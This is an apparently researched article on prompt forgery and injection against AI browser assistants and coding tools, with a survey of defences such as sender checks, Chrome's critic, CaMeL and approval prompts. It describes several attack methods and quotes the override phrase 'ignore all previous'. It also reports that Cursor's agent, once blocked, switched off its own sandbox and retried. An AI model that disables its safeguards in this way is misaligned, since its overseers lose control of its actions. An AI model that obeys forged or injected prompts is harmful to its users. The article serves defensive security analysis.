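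OX Security reported the two extensions to Google on December 29, 2025, and Google announced a review the next day. Both were still in the Chrome Web Store when Swiss IT Magazine covered the case in *KI-Chats von 900'000 Nutzern könnten abgeflossen sein*.

A good rating doesn't protect users much either. Researchers caught Urban VPN Proxy collecting AI chats in December 2025, according to TechRadar. The extension had more than six million installations and an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. An operator can also publish the same extension under many names, as with the 30 fake assistants Zargarov found, so the others stay available when Google removes one.

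In its 2026 survey, Unit 42 reported 18 high-risk AI-themed extensions to Google. Google removed some and warned the owners of the others about policy violations. People expect AI tools to need broad access, so an AI theme is a convenient disguise for a malicious extension. The "AI Browser Control" extension, for example, could present its permissions as necessary for an AI to operate the browser.

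Users can also end up with a malicious extension without choosing one. Zanki (2026) reports in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* that extensions stole cryptocurrency and login details. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) describes some of them as popular extensions that criminals had made malicious. The 80,000 is probably the number of people who had the extensions, not the number who lost money.

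Chrome's safeguard against hostile updates doesn't cover this attack well. According to Chromium, if an update adds permissions beyond those the user has granted, the browser disables the extension until the user agrees. An update that needs no additional permissions requires no new consent. BragJack used permissions that ad blockers commonly have, so someone who bought a popular ad blocker could add the attack without Chrome asking the extension's users for consent.

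These figures don't show how likely a particular person is to have a malicious extension, because they count installations, different cases may involve the same people, and the number of harmless extensions is missing. Most of the figures also come from companies with a commercial interest in security threats. LayerX, which Akamai has since acquired, and Unit 42's parent company sell browser security, while OX Security and Zanki's employer, Socket, sell other security products. Google acted against the extensions that Unit 42 reported, which gives that survey some outside support.

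Nobody has publicly reported a real attack in which a malicious extension commanded a browser assistant, and both The Hacker News and Xakep treat BragJack only as a demonstration. The malicious extensions in these surveys read conversations, stole passwords or redirected searches without instructing an AI agent. This partly supports the objection, since criminals seem not to need the assistant. But a real attack might be hard to recognise, because an email sent by a hijacked assistant looks much like one the user requested.

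### How vendors judged the reports

All five vendors paid Weizman bounties, ranging from $600 to $7,000, for attacks that required a malicious extension. If they had accepted the objection in its strongest form, they would have had no reason to pay for any of the attacks.

Google rejected Man in the Prompt, but its two decisions are consistent with Chromium's rules. Those rules let an extension alter a website it has access to, but not use a website to reach the camera.

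Other vendors closed reports for reasons unrelated to the objection. Anthropic treated Manifold's forged click as part of ClaudeBleed, and Perplexity initially dismissed CometJacking even though the attack needed no extension. A rejected report is therefore weak evidence that the vendor accepted the objection.

### Trusting a project folder

Forever Security's October 2026 findings on the browsers inside AI coding tools led to a similar dispute. The company tested Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, and named the problem EMBRACE, for an embedded browser that users trust like a real one.

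According to Help Net Security, an ordinary browser prevents a web page from running commands on the computer, stops a local file from reading other files and keeps control of its own address bar. The five vendors had loosened their browsers' restrictions to suit the assistant. Forever Security found a way to break one of these rules in each product.

In Cursor, a harmless-looking button on a web page concealed a command for the agent. The developer had to approve the command, but a single key press was enough. Cursor's sandbox, which limits what programs can do, then blocked it. The agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack's success depended on the model, and it didn't work every time. Cursor released a fix on October 1, three weeks after Forever Security's report, and GitHub fixed the false address in Copilot on October 13,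 before receiving a report.

The dispute concerns the other three tools. The attacker prepares a project that looks like a dull financial report, and the developer opens it and clicks a link the assistant provides. The linked page could then read files anywhere on the computer. Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted the page to the project's folder, but the restriction did not apply to a background script started by the page. Codex had no such restriction. In Forever Security's test, the page collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out.

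OpenAI had not replied to the report it received. Microsoft and Anthropic declined theirs because the developer had agreed to trust the folder. Their argument is reasonable and closely resembles the objection about extensions. Developers routinely run the code in projects they trust, and a malicious program can normally read the same files without any flaw in the built-in browser. On this view, the developer erred by trusting the project.

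Weizman replied that the trust prompt "provides zero protection to the user". That is an exaggeration, since a developer can still refuse to trust a stranger's project, but someone who has just downloaded a project to work on it probably won't.

The folder check is a better argument against the vendors. If trusting a project meant letting its pages read the whole disk, Claude Desktop and VS Code would have had no reason to confine those pages to the project's folder. A developer might also trust a project enough to open a report but not to run its programs. Anthropic accepted a similar report from Noma Security, which suggests that it did not regard the trust prompt as a complete answer.

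Only Forever Security's account supports the technical findings on these three tools. Without a fix for Codex or VS Code, a developer's main protection is being careful about which projects to trust and which of their files to open.

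## How to check instructions when no channel is trusted by default

An assistant that trusts no channel by default still reads what arrives, because a prompt from a link or from a button on the vendor's website may be exactly what the user wants. "Untrusted" means only that an instruction gains no authority from the channel it came through. A bank clerk likewise reads a posted request for a transfer but doesn't pay out merely because it is on the customer's notepaper. Most of the assistants in the cases above accepted the equivalent of notepaper, such as an address under claude.ai or a message in the panel's format.

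### The minimum rule

K. J. Biba worked on a similar problem for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level. For programs, the level reflects how far their users can be trusted, and for data, how much harm sabotage could do. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program that reads data from a lower level drops to that level:

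new level of the program = min(level of the program, level of the data)

The program may then change only data at or below its new level. Biba proved that, as a result, information passing along a chain of programs and files can't end at a higher level than it started at.

Applied to a browser assistant, the rule is that an instruction is no more trustworthy than the least trusted component able to alter it on the way. If t₁ to tₙ are the levels of the instruction's author and of every such component, then

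trust in the instruction = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

In the ClaudeBleed example, the user and Claude in Chrome would have trust level 3, Anthropic's website (claude.ai) level 2, another installed extension level 1 and an unknown website level 0. An onboarding request starts with the user's click, passes through claude.ai's code and reaches Claude in Chrome. Another extension with access to claude.ai can alter the request on the way, so the request's trust level is min(3, 2, 1, 3) = 1. Claude in Chrome treated it as level 3, like text typed into the panel.

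The rule depends on who could have altered the instruction, whether or not anyone did, so a user's genuine click on the onboarding button also gets a 1. Claude in Chrome could not distinguish the genuine request from the forged one, so it had no basis for treating them differently.

The main drawback, which Biba saw, is that levels can fall but never rise. A program that had read one unreliable file could not do important work again until someone restarted it, which the MITRE report calls "rather disagreeable behavior". An assistant that reads web pages all day would soon be unable to send email. A practical system therefore needs a way to restore trust. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term "endorsement" for a step in which the user vouches for a piece of data. Confirming an action works similarly but covers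 only that action.

### Five checks on one request

Suppose an assistant receives the request "Forward my last five emails to Dana", followed by an outside address. The user may have typed it because Dana is their accountant and the emails are invoices. An attacker could send the same words, so the assistant has to look at more than the wording.

The check should start by comparing the sender's address with the panel's, as Lee and colleagues recommend. The panel must also be a page that other extensions can't change, since otherwise a correct address proves little.

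The next check is for a trusted event, in this case an Enter keypress in the panel that the browser marks as coming from the user. The code for this check has to be somewhere the attacker can't change it, because an extension that controls a chat page could remove the page's own check. For a scheduled task, the check has to look for a record of the user's earlier approval instead.

The assistant should also limit which requests it accepts through each channel. The panel is meant for any request the user has, so a request to forward emails may arrive through it. An onboarding button only needs to start a practice task, and a link only needs to fill in the prompt box. If a request to forward emails arrives through the onboarding button, the assistant should refuse it, even if Anthropic's own code sent it.

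After accepting the request, the assistant has to check that each action fits the task. Suppose one of the five emails contains a hidden instruction to copy in a second recipient. The user named only Dana, so the assistant should not add the second recipient. Like Lee and colleagues' guardrail, this check is useless if an attacker wrote the request.

Finally, before anything leaves the account, the browser should ask the user to confirm in a window that web pages and extensions can't draw over or click. The window should show the real recipient, the five subject lines, and where the request came from. An extension could still draw a false confirmation inside a web page, but clicking it would not release the emails.

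*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes building the confirmation directly from the action the software is about to carry out, without using a language model to describe it. This makes it harder for an attacker to give a dangerous action a harmless label, as LayerX did with Claude. The method needs no extra model calls, so the only added delay is the time the user takes to decide.

An accurate description of the action may still leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Dana's address may be correct, for example, but the fifth email may be a password reset instead of an invoice. Showing the subject lines, rather than only "Send to Dana?", would help with this.

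The table lists one check that would have stopped each case, and what it would have required.

| Case | Check | What it would have required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man in the Prompt | Trusted event | A prompt box that other extensions can't alter |
| CometJacking | Limit on the channel | Links that fill in a prompt but don't send it |
| Gemini panel in Chrome | Sender | Exempting the panel's page from extension rules |
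| SquareX's attack on Comet | Limit on the channel | No web page able to start programs on the computer |
| ShadowPrompt | Sender | Accepting messages only from the exact origin |
| ClaudeBleed | Limit on the channel | Preset tasks only, with no free text or approvals from the website |
| Forged click in Claude in Chrome | Trusted event | Ignoring clicks made by scripts |
| Permission setting in Claude's panel | Limit on the channel | A panel address that can't turn off approvals |
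| BragJack on Comet | Sender | Commands only from pages that extensions can't alter |
| BragJack on Edge | Limit on the channel | Holding each prompt to the limits of the mode in which it arrived |
| BragJack on Opera Neon and Claude | Probably sender | Commands only from pages that extensions can't alter |
| Forged prompts in eight products | Sender | Accepting new tasks only from the panel's exact address |
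| Forged data requests in nine products | Limit on the channel | Giving content scripts only harmless entries |
| BrowserOS after its redesign | Sender | A local server that rejects requests from websites |
| Zenity's email attack on Claude | Fit with the task | Blocking actions that a request to summarize the inbox doesn't cover |

Comparing actions with the task is the main check only in Zenity's attack, where the user's request was genuine. A protected confirmation would have added a second barrier in the cases that ended in an action such as sending an email or sharing a file. It would not have protected the stored API keys, which the attacker read directly.

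### Chrome's critic and origin sets

Some attacks will get past these checks, so designers also try to limit what a misled assistant can do. Google published its design for Gemini in Chrome in December 2025. Most of it addresses indirect prompt injection, which Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls the main new threat to agentic browsers.

One model, the planner, reads web pages and proposes the next action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered text from the page, so hidden instructions can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

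Google also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. One list, or origin set, covers sites the agent may only read, and another covers sites where it may also click and type. To summarize a news article in an email, the agent would need to read the news site and act in Gmail. The browser would not show the model an ad on the news page if the ad came from an unrelated origin. A component that doesn't see web content must approve each origin before it is added.

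The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner still found Gemini reading frames from other origins in early 2026.

An agent can also leak data by putting it in a web address, as BrowserOS did with the summary of the stolen paper. To prevent this, Chrome lets the agent open an address written by the model only if that address is already known to be public. This rule should also work against a forged prompt, because it doesn't depend on what the user supposedly asked for.

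The critic and the origin sets do depend on it. If a forged prompt tells Gemini to forward five emails, opening Gmail and pressing send both serve the stated goal. Google's confirmations would then be the main protection. Chrome asks the user before the agent signs in with a saved password or visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. For purchases and messages, Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause", which suggests this confirmation partly relies on a model recognising the action.

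Google tests the design with automated attacks and measures how many succeed, but Parker gives no results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much protection each layer adds.

### CaMeL and its successors

Google's critic draws partly on CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025. CaMeL divides the work between two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). The privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before it receives any web page or email. The quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't use tools. It can only fill in values that the program needs, such as an address. Ordinary software then runs the program, so hidden text in an email can change a value but can't add a step.

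An attacker may only need to change a value. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the plan is to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. Anyone who posted a false address for Bob would receive the message, even though the assistant followed the plan correctly. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before the assistant uses a tool, CaMeL checks this record against a policy, which might forbid sending messages to an address taken from an untrusted source.

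CaMeL makes these checks while the plan runs, so it may detect a violation only after most of the work is done. CaMeLoT checks the plan before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every path the program could take, then uses a model checker, a tool that tests a rule on all of them. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

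CaMeLoT also applies a version of the minimum rule, giving a value computed from several sources the label of the least trusted one. But it labels anything the privileged model writes into the program as trusted, and anything from the user's query as nearly as trusted. An attacker's address in a forged prompt would get one of these two labels, so a rule that blocks untrusted recipients would allow it.

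Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents with tools such as email and banking, with comparable task performance. Kolluri and colleagues report that designs of this type lose up to 30 percent of completed tasks. They attribute part of the gap to scoring, because researchers usually let the unprotected agent act freely but count a task as failed if the protected agent would have had to ask the user for approval.

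Planning everything in advance is harder for an agent that works by looking at a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. Their plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, a Microsoft design that consults the planner again at each step, used 29.6 times as many.

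Foerster and colleagues say that their design retains up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the agent completed 31 of 109 tasks, or 28 percent. The 109 appear to be the tasks that Claude had completed without the protection, so an ordinary user, who gets one attempt, would lose considerably more performance than the 57 percent figure suggests.

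An attacker could also steer the agent onto a branch that was already in the plan. In one test, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped some versions of this attack but not all.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the approach to systems of several agents. This could matter when, for example, Atlas sends Amazon's Rufus a request to place an order.

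### Designs that take the prompt as genuine

Kolluri and colleagues studied how often a protected agent has to interrupt the user. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tracks whether untrusted data has influenced a decision. It asks for approval only when an action would break a rule. If asked to do ten jobs listed in an email, it can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of requesting ten approvals.

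The table shows their results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model. Prudentia's approval figure is derived from their statement that it needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals than the basic agent.

| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
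| Same agent with data tracking | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

In a separate test on websites, hidden instructions diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading the untrusted text.

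No users took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop the attacks.

Prudentia interrupts the user less often because it trusts the user's prompt. If an attacker forges the request to forward five emails, Prudentia treats both the decision to forward them and Dana's address as trusted. The agent doesn't need to read the emails, so under the rules that Kolluri and colleagues describe, it would probably forward them without asking. The basic agent interrupts more often and would at least have given the user a chance to refuse.

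Kolluri and colleagues state that they trust the user and leave malicious user prompts out of scope, as CaMeL and FIDES do. These designs address what happens after the user gives an instruction, so a vendor still has to verify that the instruction came from the user.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) say that treating the prompt as trusted leaves a gap, and they suggest screening it for suspicious links, unusual text and phrases such as "ignore all previous". A request to forward five emails contains none of these, so screening would do little to stop it. Their other proposal is more useful because it applies no matter who wrote the prompt. The assistant could read freely, but it would need light confirmation before making changes within the user's own account and stronger approval before sending an email or a payment.

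Narrow permissions have the same advantage. If an assistant can draft emails but not send them, a forged prompt produces drafts that the user still has to send. However, the user also has to send every legitimate email themselves. Permissions also tend to grow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that each click on "always allow" extends what an agent may do, and that none of the products surveyed had a systematic way to reduce those permissions.

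### What organisations can do

An organisation can't repair a vendor's missing check, but it can use an allowlist to limit which extensions run alongside the assistant. Employees can then install only those that their administrators have approved. This would keep out most of the malicious AI tools that Unit 42 and others found. It would not help if criminals bought an approved ad blocker and added an attack in an update.

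A separate browser profile for the assistant gives more protection. Each profile has its own extensions and logins, so administrators can set up one that contains only the assistant and the accounts it needs. BragJack and ClaudeBleed both start from another extension, and this profile would have none. ShadowPrompt would still have worked, since it needed only a website, but the attacker could have reached only the accounts in that profile. Borah similarly advises companies to keep email, cloud administration and source code out of the profiles that agents use. But a company that bought the assistant to handle email can't keep email out of the assistant's profile.

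IANS's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026), a security advisory firm's response to ClaudeBleed, recommends step-up authentication, which requires users to prove their identity again before a sensitive action. In Zenity's tests, Claude could wait for a one-time code in the user's email and enter it, but a passkey that requires a fingerprint or a touch on a physical device is much harder for a browser agent to use. The website has to support this, however, and mail services don't normally ask for a fingerprint before forwarding a message.

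IANS also advises companies to buy only assistants that log every action, the prompt that led to it and the data returned. If the prompt was forged, an ordinary log would wrongly show that the user asked for the emails to be forwarded. To be useful in an investigation, the log must also record which page sent the prompt and whether a trusted event preceded it.

Neither Borah nor IANS measures how much these precautions reduce attacks. Separate profiles have the clearest rationale because they remove the other extensions that most of these attacks require.

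### Where the checking has to stop

All of these checks rely on accurate information from another component. The background script accepts the sender's address because the browser process supplied it. The panel accepts a keystroke because the browser marked it as trusted, and the browser in turn relies on the operating system. An attacker who controls the operating system can fake all of this, including the confirmation window. Adding another checker doesn't solve the problem, because that checker would also need to be checked.

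Wang and colleagues call using a second language model as the judge a circular dependency, because an attacker who can mislead the first model may be able to mislead the second in the same way. They rightly argue that only the user can say definitively what the user wants, but the user's answer also has to pass through software, which must itself be checked.

In practice, designers stop at a component they can protect well. The MITRE report describes such a component, called a reference monitor. Every access has to go through it, nobody without authority can change it, and its builders can prove that it enforces the rules. A language model doesn't meet the last condition, since nobody can prove how it will respond to every input. A modern browser process doesn't fully meet it either, because it is too large for a complete proof.

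It is still sensible to trust the browser process without checking it further. It already controls which data each website can read, so users depend on it whether or not they have an assistant. Using it to identify the sender of a prompt therefore adds little to what they have to trust, whereas relying on the vendor's web page means also trusting the site's code, its suppliers' code and every extension that can alter the page.

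### One authenticated channel, or authority for each action

Some designers would put most of their effort into securing the channel. If only the user can write to the panel, and the assistant accepts tasks only from the panel, then forged prompts can't get in and the assistant doesn't need to question the user again.

The other view is that actions such as sending an email, sharing a file or making a payment should each need the user's approval, even when they follow from a valid prompt. This would also protect against vague requests and against hidden instructions, which an authenticated channel does not stop. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and so authorises whatever an attacker has written there.

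The number of separate approvals depends on what counts as an action. Suppose the assistant opens Gmail and then, for each of the five emails, opens the message, clicks "Forward", enters Dana's address and clicks "Send". The user would give 21 approvals if every step needed one, five if only each "Send" did, and one if they approved a list of all five emails. In Kolluri and colleagues' website test, the basic agent needed between one and nearly four approvals on average to post a comment or upvote a post.

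People don't put up with approval requests for long. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request hadn't made the effects clear. The 80 cases show that an approval step offers no protection once the user has turned it off. Because all 290 reports involve damage, they don't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

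Even users who read the requests may miss an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

Vendors nevertheless rely heavily on approval. Wang and colleagues found it in 15 of the 21 agent products they surveyed in April 2026. They found none that used a model to compare actions with the user's intention, and took this as a sign that the industry had learned to prefer human decisions. But four months earlier, Google had announced that Chrome's critic does this, so the absence may reflect their choice of products more than an industry preference.

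The sender check should come first because it requires no effort from users and would have stopped many of the forged prompts. It is not enough by itself, since vendors have repeatedly trusted the wrong sender, and Anthropic's first patch for ClaudeBleed failed soon after its release. Even with an authenticated channel, an assistant could ask the user once before sending a group of emails out of the account, and otherwise read, search and draft without interrupting. For the request to forward five emails, the user would answer one question, and a user who had never heard of Dana would have good reason to say no.
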